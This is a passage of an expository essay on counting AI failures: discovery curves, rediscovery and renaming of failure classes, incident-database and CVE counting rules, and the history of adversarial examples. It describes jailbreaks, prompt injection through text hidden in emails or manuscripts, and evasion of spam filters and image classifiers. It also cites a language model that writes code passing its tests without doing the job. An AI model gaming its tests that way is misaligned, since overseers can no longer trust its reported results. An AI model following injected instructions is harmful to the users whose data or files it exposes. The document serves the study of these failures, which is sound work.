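# Rediscovery, Renaming and Publication Incentives in the Record of AI Failures

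## What a record of AI failures counts

The published record of AI failures consists of research papers, incident databases, company disclosures and news stories about artificial intelligence systems that did something their makers or users did not want. Some of these systems failed in ordinary use, and others because a researcher or an attacker set out to make them fail. The record has grown quickly. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued attacks on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and found 3 papers describing such attacks from the first half of 2023 and 259 from the first months of 2026. The number of papers does not show how many new kinds of failure researchers are finding, since many papers can describe the same kind.

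*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, is one of four terms that come up constantly in this literature. It means satisfying the stated objective while defeating its purpose. For example, if a company scores its customer-service program by how few complaints remain open each evening, a program that closes every complaint without answering it gets a perfect score.

An *adversarial example*, also called an evasion attack, is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. The change may be too slight for a person to notice, as when an image classifier mislabels a photograph that looks unchanged.

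A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to produce output that its safety training is meant to prevent. The person who writes it usually wants that output.

In a *prompt injection*, a language model follows instructions hidden in material it processes, against the wishes of its user or operator. The user is often the victim. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the assistant carries out an instruction that the sender planted in it.

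### Reports, incidents and classes

A *failure report* is one published account of an AI system failing, or of somebody making it fail. A *failure class* is a kind of failure with a shared mechanism, and many reports can belong to it. A *variant* is a report that belongs to the same class as an earlier one but differs in details such as the model or the language. Deciding whether two mechanisms are the same requires separate tests.

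A count of AI failures depends heavily on the unit chosen. Iyer and colleagues extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks from 863 papers. Merging spellings, aliases and duplicates reduced these to 2,521 groups, which fell into 401 categories of their classification scheme. The largest figure is about sixteen times the smallest, and a careless writer could quote any of the three as the number of known attacks. Even the 401 categories don't match classes of failure cleanly, because sixty of them each hold ten or more distinct techniques and the scheme includes methods for generating attacks alongside the attacks themselves.

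Databases of real-world harm use another unit, the incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, groups all reports about an event under one number, as *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes. By 2024 it held more than 3,000 reports on over 750 incidents, or roughly four reports per incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). If two warehouse robots in two cities misread the same kind of sign in the same way, the database counts two incidents, even though both belong to the same failure class.

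The database's editors faced a form of this problem because a single machine-learning system can produce many nearly identical incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed filing these as "variants", along with a separate tier of "issues" for risks that had not yet led to an event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes the database's variants as sharing similar causes, harms and system characteristics with an incident already on file. That is narrower than the sense defined above, which requires only a shared mechanism, even if the harm and the system differ.

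### The discovery curve

A *discovery curve* plots the cumulative number of distinct failure classes known against time or *search effort*, the amount of searching done in a period (measured in papers, researchers or test hours, for instance). Ecologists have long drawn such curves for species. *Bayesian nonparametric modelling of sequential discoveries* (2020) defines the general form, the accumulation curve, as the number of distinct entities, Kₙ, among the first n objects observed. Kₙ rises by one when an object belongs to a new species and otherwise stays the same, so it never falls or exceeds n. Nearly every object found early in a survey belongs to a new species, but most later ones are repeats.

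People use such a curve to infer how much remains undiscovered. A flattening curve suggests that few classes remain, a steep one that many do. *Taxonomic efforts in deep sea hydrothermal vents are approaching total coverage* reports that biologists describe about twelve new vent species a year, that the rate is not increasing, and that the curve is nearing a ceiling. *New Species in the Old World* plots the discovery of 125,854 European animal species since 1758 and finds three successive stretches, each steeper than the one before. It concludes from this that the inventory was far from complete.

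If the curve of AI failure classes were flattening, a team about to release a system could treat the list of known classes as a nearly complete checklist. If the curve were steep, the team would have to expect failures that nobody has yet thought to test for. Software testers already reason this way about program faults. *STADS* (2018) uses statistical methods from ecology to estimate the chance that the next test finds something new.

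A running total of the figures that Iyer and colleagues give for each half-year produces a rough curve of this sort for attacks on language models.

| Period | Papers | Attacks claimed as new | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Second half of 2023 | 42 | 68 | 79 |
| First half of 2024 | 74 | 101 | 180 |
| Second half of 2024 | 120 | 142 | 322 |
| First half of 2025 | 183 | 235 | 557 |
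| Second half of 2025 | 182 | 259 | 816 |
| First half of 2026 (part) | 259 | 357 | 1,173 |

The curve steepens throughout, even though the last row covers little more than half of its period because the team consulted its source database in April 2026. This would ordinarily suggest that the field is nowhere near the end of its discoveries, but the column of new attacks counts claims of novelty, and there are nearly three times as many claims as occupied categories. The team removed the false claims it could find but could not detect one that no other paper contradicted, so it treats its count of novel attacks as an upper bound. The number of papers also rose faster than the number of claims, so much of the slope may come from more people looking for attacks.

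Biologists know the second difficulty well. *New Species in the Old World* attributes the rising curve of species descriptions in Europe to two opposed processes: new species become harder to find as the known ones accumulate, while the tools for collecting them and telling them apart improve. *Taxonomic description curves of major lineages are influenced by biological and societal factors* reports that chordates, the group that includes the vertebrates, reached a tenth of their present number of described species in 60 years, while haptophytes, a group of single-celled algae, took 183. Nature alone is unlikely to explain that gap.

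The set of animal species in Europe hardly changes while taxonomists catalogue it, but AI developers keep building systems that can fail in ways earlier ones could not. Prompt injection, for example, was not possible until there were models that took instructions in ordinary text. The count of AI failures could therefore keep rising even if the records were kept perfectly.

### Five events that look like a discovery

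The record of AI failures is far from perfect, because at least five different events can add what looks like a new failure. An invented case shows how they differ. A program that marks school essays gives longer essays higher marks regardless of content, because the longer essays it learned from tended to be better.

The first finding comes in 2015, when an education researcher tests the program, demonstrates the effect and publishes it as "length bias". The count of failure classes correctly rises by one, and 2015 is the right date as far as anyone knows.

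*Rediscovery* means finding a known class of failure again without knowing of the earlier finding. In 2019 a team that builds software for ranking job applications notices that its model prefers long covering letters. The team publishes the effect as "letter inflation", unaware that a paper in an education journal reported the same class four years earlier. Someone who lists both papers without seeing the connection counts one class as two and wrongly dates the second to 2019, while someone who knows only the later paper gets the count right but dates the class four years late.

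**A renaming.** In 2021 a third group, which knows the 2015 paper, studies the same effect in chatbots and calls it the "padding premium". The two names are now *synonyms*, meaning that they refer to the same failure class. A count of names goes up by one, and the class seems to have originated a second time in 2021. Authors can also rename a class without knowing it, as the 2019 team did, so a report may be both a rediscovery and a renaming.

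Suppose someone shows in 2022 that a program for marking French essays rewards length, like earlier essay-marking programs, and presents this as a new failure called "French overlength". Schools in France can use the result, but the mechanism was already known. Counting it as a new failure inflates the total and overstates how many new failures were found in 2022.

In 2024 a retired examiner publishes notes from a 2008 trial in which an early marking program did the same thing. The examiner calls it "the long-essay problem". This is the most recently published of the five reports, but it describes the earliest demonstration. A compiler who mistakes it for a new failure adds a false entry to the count and dates it sixteen years too late.

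One class of failure, first demonstrated in 2008, would appear as five failures between 2015 and 2024 in a list built from names and publication dates. The *inflation* of the record is the number of names minus the number of distinct classes, which here is four. Merging the synonyms lowers the curve of cumulative failures. *Backdating*, which moves a class to the date of its earliest known demonstration, shifts the remaining step to the left. Both corrections flatten the recent end of the curve, which people look at to judge whether discovery is slowing down.

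### Merton on multiple discovery

Nobody in the invented case behaved badly, and the history of science suggests that at least the second event can happen without misconduct. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton made independent discovery a subject of study in its own right. He called cases in which several scientists independently find the same thing "multiples", and cases with a single finder "singletons". In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) treated multiples as normal and singletons as the cases that need explaining. His boldest formulation, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". One of his examples was the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

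Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that there were thousands of recorded cases of people independently making the same discovery. He argued that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. The idea's own history supported him, since writers as different as Macaulay, Engels and Einstein had already remarked on the pattern. Merton noted that even a published finding may go unnoticed and enter the science only when someone makes it again. He also saw some benefit in this repetition, because a result that several people reach independently is more likely to be heard and usually more likely to be true. A duplicate that distorts a count of failure classes can still be decent evidence that the failure is real.

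The frequency of independent discovery is less clear than Merton's phrasing implies. Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous cases show only that it is possible, and he gathers studies that tried to measure how often it happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone else had beaten them to a result at least once. Clancy estimates from the same survey that the risk for any single project was only about 2.5%, and a study of structural biology from 1999 to 2017 found a risk of 2.9%. Disputes over who invented first involved only about 0.02% of American patent applications. Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 2–3% chance each year of being published by someone else, the odds are better than even that nobody else will have published it after twenty years.

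These figures are evidence against the claim that every discovery is a multiple, but they are consistent with the more modest claim that most working scientists will at some time, in good faith, find what someone else has already found. None of the rates comes from AI research, so they could be too high or too low for that field. Most of them measure near-simultaneous discovery, whereas a forgotten failure may be rediscovered decades later. Long gaps are most likely when two groups do not read each other's work. Clancy cites the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was stuck on a problem for twenty years until the end of the Cold War put him in touch with Soviet colleagues who had done a great deal of work on such problems. Clancy also finds that independent discovery is more frequent for ideas that everyone expects to matter, which probably include failures in widely used chatbots.

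The only direct figure for AI comes from Iyer and colleagues, who reviewed suspicious claims of novelty by hand. They confirmed five rediscoveries that did not credit the earlier work, compared with more than a thousand claims they did not overturn. Five is a lower bound, for the reason already given. But if the true share is close to the few per cent that Clancy reports, rediscovery accounts for only a small part of the inflation, and renamings and variants must account for most of it.

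### Failures missing from the record

The record can also omit whole classes of failure. A company that notices its chatbot giving out customers' addresses may fix the fault and tell nobody. If no one has published a case of the same kind, that failure class is undated and uncounted, and when an outsider later finds it and publishes a paper, the paper will be mistaken for the first discovery.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes "systemic underreporting" of harms from AI. It examines the AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It warns that the OECD monitor's filters let in material that is not a discrete incident, such as stories that blend several cases. Even so, it says a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most forms of harm.

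That judgement concerns events and applies only partly to failure classes. One published case puts a class on the list, so further unpublished cases of that class don't change the number of classes. The count misses a class when all its cases stayed private or when nobody noticed its only published case. Catalogues miss some of the second kind even when they search for them. Iyer and colleagues checked their own extraction and found that it had missed 9 of 85 attacks, mostly lesser-known ones.

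There is little reason to expect duplicates and omissions to cancel out, because duplicates accumulate around widely studied failures, while omissions occur among those that hardly anyone has looked at. A list could have the right total and still count some failures more than once and leave others out.

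## When two reports describe the same failure

Anyone who counts failure classes has to decide whether each new report belongs with an earlier one. Defining a class by its mechanism partly answers this, but people who keep lists of AI failures also group reports by harm, remedy, what an attacker must be able to do, or the kind of system that failed. Each rule is useful, but different rules can give very different totals for the same reports.

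### Five rules for sameness

A mechanism rule groups two reports together if the same cause explains both. The rule works well for the essay-marking program and the program that ranks job applications, provided that both learned from examples in which the longer texts tended to be better. Someone who understood the first case could have predicted the second. But people can describe a cause at any level of detail. "The model learned a pattern that does not always hold" covers a large share of all failures in machine learning, while a description of a model's individual numerical settings fits only that model. A tester may also be unable to see the cause from outside. If two chatbots cite court cases that don't exist, their behaviour looks the same, though one may have had no relevant information and the other may have copied a satirical web page.

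A regulator who wants to know how often software gives patients the wrong dose should group reports by harm, because the harm to the patient is the same whatever the cause. But that grouping can be useless for cataloguing failures. One driverless car might hit a cyclist because its camera system misclassified her as a shadow, and another because its map was out of date. The injuries are the same, but correcting the map does not fix the camera system.

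Programmers often prefer to count two faults as one if a single fix removes both. This works when two phone apps crash because they rely on the same faulty library. But many remedies for AI failures address several unrelated problems. A company that has a person check every outgoing message will catch insults, leaked addresses and wrong prices, but these are different failures. The rule also can't be used to group failures that nobody can yet fix. And when somebody invents a single fix for two failures, the count falls even though the failures haven't changed.

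Grouping failures by the abilities an attacker needs is useful to a company deciding whether to let the public download a model, because the download makes possible every attack that requires a copy of the model. But the same grouping would put together everything a person can do by typing into a chatbot, from extracting another customer's data to making the chatbot swear. It also doesn't apply to failures without an attacker, which include most specification gaming.

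If failures are classified by kind of system, an old failure counts as new each time it appears in a new kind of product. A preference for long texts would count once for essays, again for job applications and a third time for chatbots. Still, this classification is natural for people who build one kind of system, and some failures are confined to one kind. For example, messages between AI agents (programs that take actions on someone's behalf) cannot go wrong in a product with only one agent.

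### Three hard pairs

A spammer can get an email past a filter by adding harmless words, and a researcher can make a classifier mislabel an image by altering it too slightly for anyone to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not require the change in an adversarial example to be invisible, so both cases fit its definition. Whether a change is noticeable depends on human perception, and the model errs either way.

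Under the other rules, this pair mostly counts as two different failures. An unwanted advertisement and a mislabelled photograph are different harms, and training the filter on padded emails does not protect the image classifier. But the general remedy, training on altered examples, is the same in both cases, so remedies, like mechanisms, can be described at different levels of detail. Anyone who puts the two in one class must also give that class the earlier date, because spammers were attacking filters years before researchers altered images in this way.

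The next pair of failures involves no attacker. A researcher breeds simulated creatures to travel as far as possible, and one lineage gains speed from an error in the simulated physics. A language model, told to make a program pass its tests, writes code that passes them without doing the job. Correcting the physics would not improve the tests, so a rule that classifies failures by their remedy puts these two in separate classes. A detailed description of the mechanism also separates them, because one system exploits an error in its environment and the other exploits a gap in how people check its work. A broader description puts both in one class, specification gaming, because both systems searched for a high score and found an unintended way to get one. There is a good case for using the broader description when counting failure classes, because it supports the prediction that any thorough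 search for a high score is liable to end this way if the score is an imperfect measure of what people want.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are harder to compare because the two terms classify failures by different criteria. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak by its aim and a prompt injection by how it works: it exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party. They add a condition about access for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in a document or web page that the model will read. One event can meet more than one of these definitions, and Vassilev and colleagues mention that a jailbreak could be injected.

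Jailbreaks and injections usually harm different people and need different remedies. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection against a hidden instruction to forward an email, because forwarding an email is not a dangerous request. A broad enough description of the mechanism would cover both, since in each case the model gives an attacker's text more authority than its developer intended, but keeping two classes seems better for most purposes. The classes overlap, so anyone compiling a record of failures has to decide where a jailbreak delivered by injection belongs, or they will count it twice.

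### The same reports, different curves

A small invented record shows how much the rule matters. It has two reports a year, so differences in search effort have no effect.

| Year | Report | Mechanism | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | An essay marker favours long essays | Length preference | Unfair judgement |
| 2020 | A certificate checker accepts an altered scan | Altered input | Unfair judgement |
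| 2021 | A loan scorer favours long applications | Length preference | Unfair judgement |
| 2021 | A peer-review assistant obeys text hidden in a manuscript | Hidden instruction | Unfair judgement |
| 2022 | A spam filter passes a padded fraudulent email | Altered input | Stolen money |
| 2022 | A program that ranks bids for contracts favours long ones | Length preference | Unfair judgement |
| 2023 | An email assistant obeys text hidden in a message | Hidden instruction | Leaked files |
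| 2023 | A car misreads an altered road sign | Altered input | Injury |

Four rules give four running totals of distinct classes.

| Reports count as the same class if they share | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and kind of system | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Mechanism | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Presence or absence of tampering with the input | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

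Someone who counted failures by mechanism would conclude that nearly all of them had been discovered. Counting the same reports by both mechanism and kind of system gives a total that rises steadily with no sign of leveling off, and grouping them by harm gives one that rises faster and faster. All four rows are correct counts.

The rows that do not involve harm are related in a useful way. Each broad class is made up of whole narrower ones, as "tampering" is made up of altered inputs and hidden instructions. The first report in a broad class must therefore also be the first in one of the narrower classes inside it. If ΔK is the number of new classes in a given period, then

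ΔK(broad rule) ≤ ΔK(narrow rule)

for any set of reports. It follows that if a narrow count has stopped rising, every broader count of the same reports has stopped too, and if a broad count is still rising, every narrower one is rising at least as fast. The reverse inferences fail. In the invented record the narrowest count keeps rising for years after the broader ones have stopped. The steep rise in claims of new attacks that Iyer and colleagues found is a rise in something close to the narrowest unit available, so taken alone it is weak evidence about broader classes.

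The harm rule can group reports that the other rules separate, and separate reports that they group, so no such inequality connects it with them. Two new harms and no new mechanism entered the record in 2023.

### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists recognized the problem of names long ago because they measure things that nobody can see. In 1904 Edward Thorndike described the *jingle fallacy*, the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the *jangle fallacy*, the assumption that two things are different because they have different names. His example was intelligence and school achievement, which he thought tests could barely distinguish.

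Research on AI has both. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) complain, without using the psychologists' terms, that discussions of AI risk may use the same word for different problems and different words for the same concern.

In a clear case of jangle, Microsoft staff write "XPIA", for cross-domain prompt injection, where most of the industry writes "indirect prompt injection". Bryan, Severi and colleagues note in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* that the two terms are interchangeable. A compiler who reads that note will make one entry for both, but a program that collects attack names from thousands of papers may well enter them separately.

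The word "injection" is a good candidate for jingle. In an SQL injection, an old kind of attack on websites, a database runs a visitor's input as commands when it should treat it as plain data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that many people were comparing prompt injection to SQL injection and putting their systems at risk as a result. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the agency as saying that the two share terminology but are not the same. Two years earlier, the NCSC had itself drawn the comparison, suggesting that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

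Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, liken the weakness behind many attacks on language models to the one behind SQL injection, because in both cases data and instructions arrive through the same channel. They and the NCSC can both be right, since the two weaknesses share a mechanism at that level of description but need different remedies. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) explains that the defence against SQL injection is to enforce a separation between data and instructions, which language models cannot reliably make. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore advises designers to limit what the whole system can do, as well as trying to keep malicious text away from the model. Accusing someone of the jingle fallacy requires a rule for what counts as the same failure, and here the rule is that the remedy must be the same.

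Jangle raises a count by adding false classes, and jingle lowers it by hiding real ones, so the two fallacies can cancel out. Suppose a list has three names. One covers two different failure classes, and the other two are synonyms for a third class. The list has as many names as classes, so its inflation is zero, but no name matches a class one-to-one.

### How working catalogues decide

The people who run catalogues have to answer these questions because they decide each day whether to create a new entry. For the AI Incident Database, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* defines a variant as an incident with the same causative factors, similar harms and the same intelligent systems as a known one. Its example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If such a system repeatedly misidentified Palestinians, the editors would file each later case under the first, because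 the system, its goals, its technical failings, the harm and the people harmed would all be the same. The rule was meant to save editors work, since they would have to process every separate incident by hand. Each variant has its own suffix after the incident's number, so people can cite the event without adding an incident to the total.

Requiring all three matches keeps groups narrow, so a different system with the same fault would normally be recorded as a new incident. But the same proposal also extends variants to types of model, such as text generators, which makes the boundary less firm. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* requires only similar systems, while *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes variants as similar events that involve the same systems. Two compilers using these descriptions could easily classify the same event differently.

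The incident database also groups its contents by cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which connects a system's goals and methods with the technical causes of its failure. This is closer to the grouping needed to count classes of failure. Totals from different databases are also hard to compare because the databases admit different events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that three commonly cited repositories define an incident differently. One of them, AIAAIC, requires a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public, whereas the AI Incident Database accepts an alleged near miss.

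Software security has a more developed rule. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme is an international scheme that assigns identifiers to security flaws, mostly through the companies that make the affected products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the main test is whether engineers can fix two flaws independently. If they can, the flaws should have separate identifiers. If one programming error occurs only when another does, the two count as a single flaw. Products should share an identifier if they share the faulty code, and otherwise have their own.

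The programme also tells its numbering authorities what to do when they are unsure. An authority that cannot tell whether two flaws need separate fixes should assign one identifier. If it cannot tell whether two products share the faulty code, it should assign separate identifiers. The first rule lowers the count and the second raises it, so any total partly reflects these defaults. When a repair is incomplete, the authority may treat the remaining flaw as new or keep the old identifier. A flaw can also appear without any change to the product, for example when faster computers make an old encryption method insecure.

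One rule is awkward to apply to prompt injection. It covers products that become vulnerable by using a function or specification of another product. If that function or specification can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely needs its own identifier; otherwise, they all share one. Read literally, the rule would make the number of entries for prompt injection depend on whether anyone can build a secure product on top of a language model, which the NCSC doubts.

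CVE totals are a poor guide to failure classes for two further reasons. First, a long series may mix several counting rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed counting independently fixable flaws instead of counting by type of vulnerability, and the current rules forbid applying any change to identifiers already assigned. Second, a CVE identifier belongs to a flaw in particular products, and kinds of weakness have a separate list. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that 99 identifiers appeared in 2025 for software built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Those could all be instances of a handful of failure classes.

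NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, rather than by a single test. Its index has 36 listings under five main headings, but only 23 different identifiers and 21 different names. Prompt injection has one identifier but appears under four headings, because attackers can use it to disrupt a service, corrupt its output, extract private information or enable misuse. Model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, has one name but three identifiers. "Evasion" and "black-box evasion" have separate identifiers, though they differ mainly in how much the attacker knows about the model. The index is a sensible guide for readers looking for defences, but none of its totals is a count of mechanisms. It also leaves out failures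 without an attacker, such as specification gaming.

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) sorts failures by the kind of system they occur in. It calls a failure "novel" if it is unique to agents and nobody has observed it in generative AI systems that are not agents, and "existing" if people have seen it in other AI systems and it matters more in agents. The table by Bryan and colleagues lists 10 novel failures and 17 existing ones. They say they left out known failures of the underlying models unless agents add something to them.

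"Novel" thus means new relative to other generative AI, not to older software or human organisations. For instance, "Organizational knowledge loss" is on the novel list, although a firm can also lose the knowledge of how to do a job after handing it to a contractor. This definition may be reasonable in a guide for people who build agents, but it does not support a historian's plotting the ten novel entries under 2025 on a discovery curve.

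Version 2.0 of the taxonomy, from June 2026, added seven categories, about a quarter as many as the original list had. Microsoft gives reasons for each, and they vary. Goal hijacking is a finer division of something already on the list, added because the first version covered the compromise of agents without properly distinguishing how an attacker gets in from what the attacker then wants. The new category for MCP and plugins gives more specific coverage to an area that the original list treated under "function compromise". Microsoft says inter-agent trust escalation mirrors the "confused deputy" problem in traditional software, in which a program misuses its special permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them, but lists it separately because the confusion now comes about through ordinary language. Microsoft makes a stronger claim of novelty for agentic supply chain compromise, arguing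 that the point of attack did not exist until agents began reading tool descriptions written by third parties.

Under a broad mechanism rule, at least three of the seven refine or are related to something older. The first version of the list drew largely on interviews and predictions, while the second drew on a year of test attacks on working systems. Some of the growth probably reflects that extra searching, which doesn't make the list less useful to testers.

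### Entries and categories in the MIT repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository lets us compare how the numbers of narrow and broad units grow. Its staff collect published frameworks, which are documents that list or classify AI risks, and extract each risk as an entry. They then sort the entries into domains, such as misinformation, and subdomains. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history of its four versions, and the last column comes from dividing the figures in that history.

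| Version | Frameworks added | Entries added (approximate) | Entries per framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 22 |

The MIT AI Risk Repository now has 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks, according to Slattery and colleagues. (The rounded additions sum to about 1,870, so they are only a rough guide.) Its December 2024 update had about 1,070 entries in 7 domains and 23 subdomains. A year later, the number of entries had grown by about 60%, while the repository still had 7 domains and had gained one subdomain.

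The larger figure mostly measures how much the repository's compilers have read. Two frameworks that both warn of misinformation can each add an entry, even if they mean the same thing. The total also depends heavily on how finely each framework divides the subject, as the last column of the table shows. Nine frameworks added about 600 entries in April 2025, and another nine added about 200 that December, but that doesn't mean three times as many new risks appeared in the spring. The dates of the additions are a poor guide to when risks were first described, because the December 2025 batch included a British government paper from 2023. The repository also calls its entries "risk categories", so a reader could mistake 1,700 for the number of categories in the classification.

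The 24 subdomains are broad enough to include most new risks, so they don't show that almost nothing new has turned up, either. "False or misleading information", for example, would remain one subdomain however many new ways of misleading people appeared. Many of the entries are also forecasts of harm rather than demonstrated failures. The number of distinct kinds of risk is presumably between 24 and 1,725. Narrowing that range would require comparing the entries with one another under a written rule.

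### Whether classes are only a convention

The invented record contains two, three, four or eight classes depending on the rule, so a total means nothing until its compiler says what counts as the same failure. A sceptic could go further and say that there is no correct number of classes, and that "inflation" is only a name for somebody else's preference for narrow ones.

Once the compiler has chosen a rule, however, evidence can show that a count is wrong. Suppose a CVE numbering authority gives two products an identifier each, and an engineer then shows that both contain the same faulty code. The rules allow only one identifier in that situation, so the correct count was always one. If the authority merges the entries, it must reject the redundant identifier.

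Deciding whether two reports describe the same failure can take judgement as well as evidence. The CVE Program leaves the authority to interpret "independently fixable", and an authority that still cannot decide after a reasonable effort should lean towards assigning an identifier. Two careful people could therefore apply the same rule and reach different totals. A compiler can measure how much they disagree by having both sort the same reports separately and comparing the results.

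Rules for grouping failures also differ in what they let people predict. If the essay marker and the job-application program share a mechanism, then retraining each on examples in which length and quality are unrelated should reduce the fault in both. If the fault disappeared in only one, that would be a reason to split the class. Grouping failures by the first letter of the product's name would also be a convention, but it would yield no predictions to test. This is the main argument for grouping by mechanism in a history of discovery, despite the trouble over levels of detail.

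When reasonable rules disagree, a compiler can try several and see which conclusions still hold. In the invented record, the claim that discovery has slowed down holds when the reports are sorted by mechanism but not when they are sorted by harm, so anyone relying on it should say which sorting they mean. The weaker claim that the total was higher in 2023 than in 2020 holds under three of the four rules. Agreement between a narrow rule and a broader version of it is less convincing than agreement between mechanism and harm, because the inequality given earlier guarantees some of the first kind, while nothing forces the mechanism and harm curves to move together. The compiler also needs to fix the rules before drawing any curves, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a reasonable rule that gives the shape they hoped for.

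## Adversarial examples, found by several research communities

Most histories of adversarial examples start with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a preprint that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posted on 21 December 2013. They found that deep networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple computing units, could mislabel a picture after a change too slight for a person to see. An illustration in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) shows one of these mistakes, in which the image classifier AlexNet labels a dog as an ostrich.

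Later papers credit the same team in similar terms. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) states that Szegedy's team was the first to demonstrate small changes to images that fool deep learning models. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) credits them with discovering adversarial examples "in deep neural networks". Both statements cover only deep learning, and within that limit they may well be right. But a reader who forgets the limit will wrongly conclude that nobody before 2013 had fooled a trained model with a small deliberate change.

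In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) say the primary misconception about their field concerns when it began. They cite eleven papers on computer security and computer vision that, in their view, implicitly accept the wrong date. They argue that researchers working on deep networks had been independently "re-discovering well-known phenomena".

### Spam filters in 2004

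Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks on spam filters. Lowd and Meek took up the problem soon afterwards. The filters were linear classifiers that gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words in an email, and blocked the email if the total was too high. Both groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message could get it past the filter and leave it readable.

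Dalvi's group also proposed defending the filter by repeatedly simulating attacks and retraining it on them. Biggio and Roli see little difference between this and adversarial training, in which developers train a deep network on adversarial examples. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues published a general classification of attacks on machine learning, and in 2007 NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held a workshop on the subject. The earlier work was therefore visible to machine-learning researchers outside computer security.

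Whether the spam filters and the deep networks failed in the same way depends on what caused each failure. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that people often took the effect for a flaw of deep networks, "even though linear classifiers have the same problem". Szegedy's team had already found it in softmax regression, a much simpler model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the effect to modern networks' largely linear behavior on inputs with many dimensions. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, this explanation contradicted the increasingly popular idea that the networks were vulnerable because they were so nonlinear.

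The arithmetic for a linear model is short. If a model multiplies each of n features by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, and an attacker can change every feature by at most ε, then the attacker can move the total by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

This sum grows with the number of features. A photograph has many pixel values, so changes that are invisible in each pixel can add up to a large change in the sum. An email has far fewer words, and a spammer has to change some of them outright. If the linear explanation is right, the two failures share a mechanism, and the number of features explains why only the changes to the photograph are invisible.

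One argument against merging them is that some definitions of "adversarial example" exclude visible changes. In 2016, *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* still held that visibly altered images "cannot be considered adversarial in nature", a rule that would also exclude a reworded email. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls that he coined the term while helping to write Szegedy's paper, where it meant a small or imperceptible change. He now prefers a definition without that condition, and the NIST taxonomy also uses one. His example is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model could tag only as "material".

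The meaning of "adversarial example" widened after 2013 until it covered what spammers had been doing for years. Unusually, the class was backdated from 2013 to 2004 because its definition changed, not because someone found a lost paper.

### Two papers in 2013

Biggio, Corona and colleagues also published in 2013, the same year as Szegedy's team. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, they attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. They cited the earlier work on spam filters and noted that it covered only linear classifiers and others with simply shaped boundaries. Their method used the gradient, which measures how a model's output changes as each feature of the input changes, and could also be applied to nonlinear models. They said a technique Golland published in 2002 had inspired it. Their work was therefore an extension of a known class of failure, not a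 rediscovery.

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team came to the problem differently, while trying to understand what deep networks had learned. The team looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. It expected to see obvious differences in the background or the objects themselves, and was surprised that the changes were almost invisible.

Both papers set up the attack as an optimisation problem. In its common form, an attacker starts from an input x and looks for an altered input x′ that

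maximises the model's error on x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

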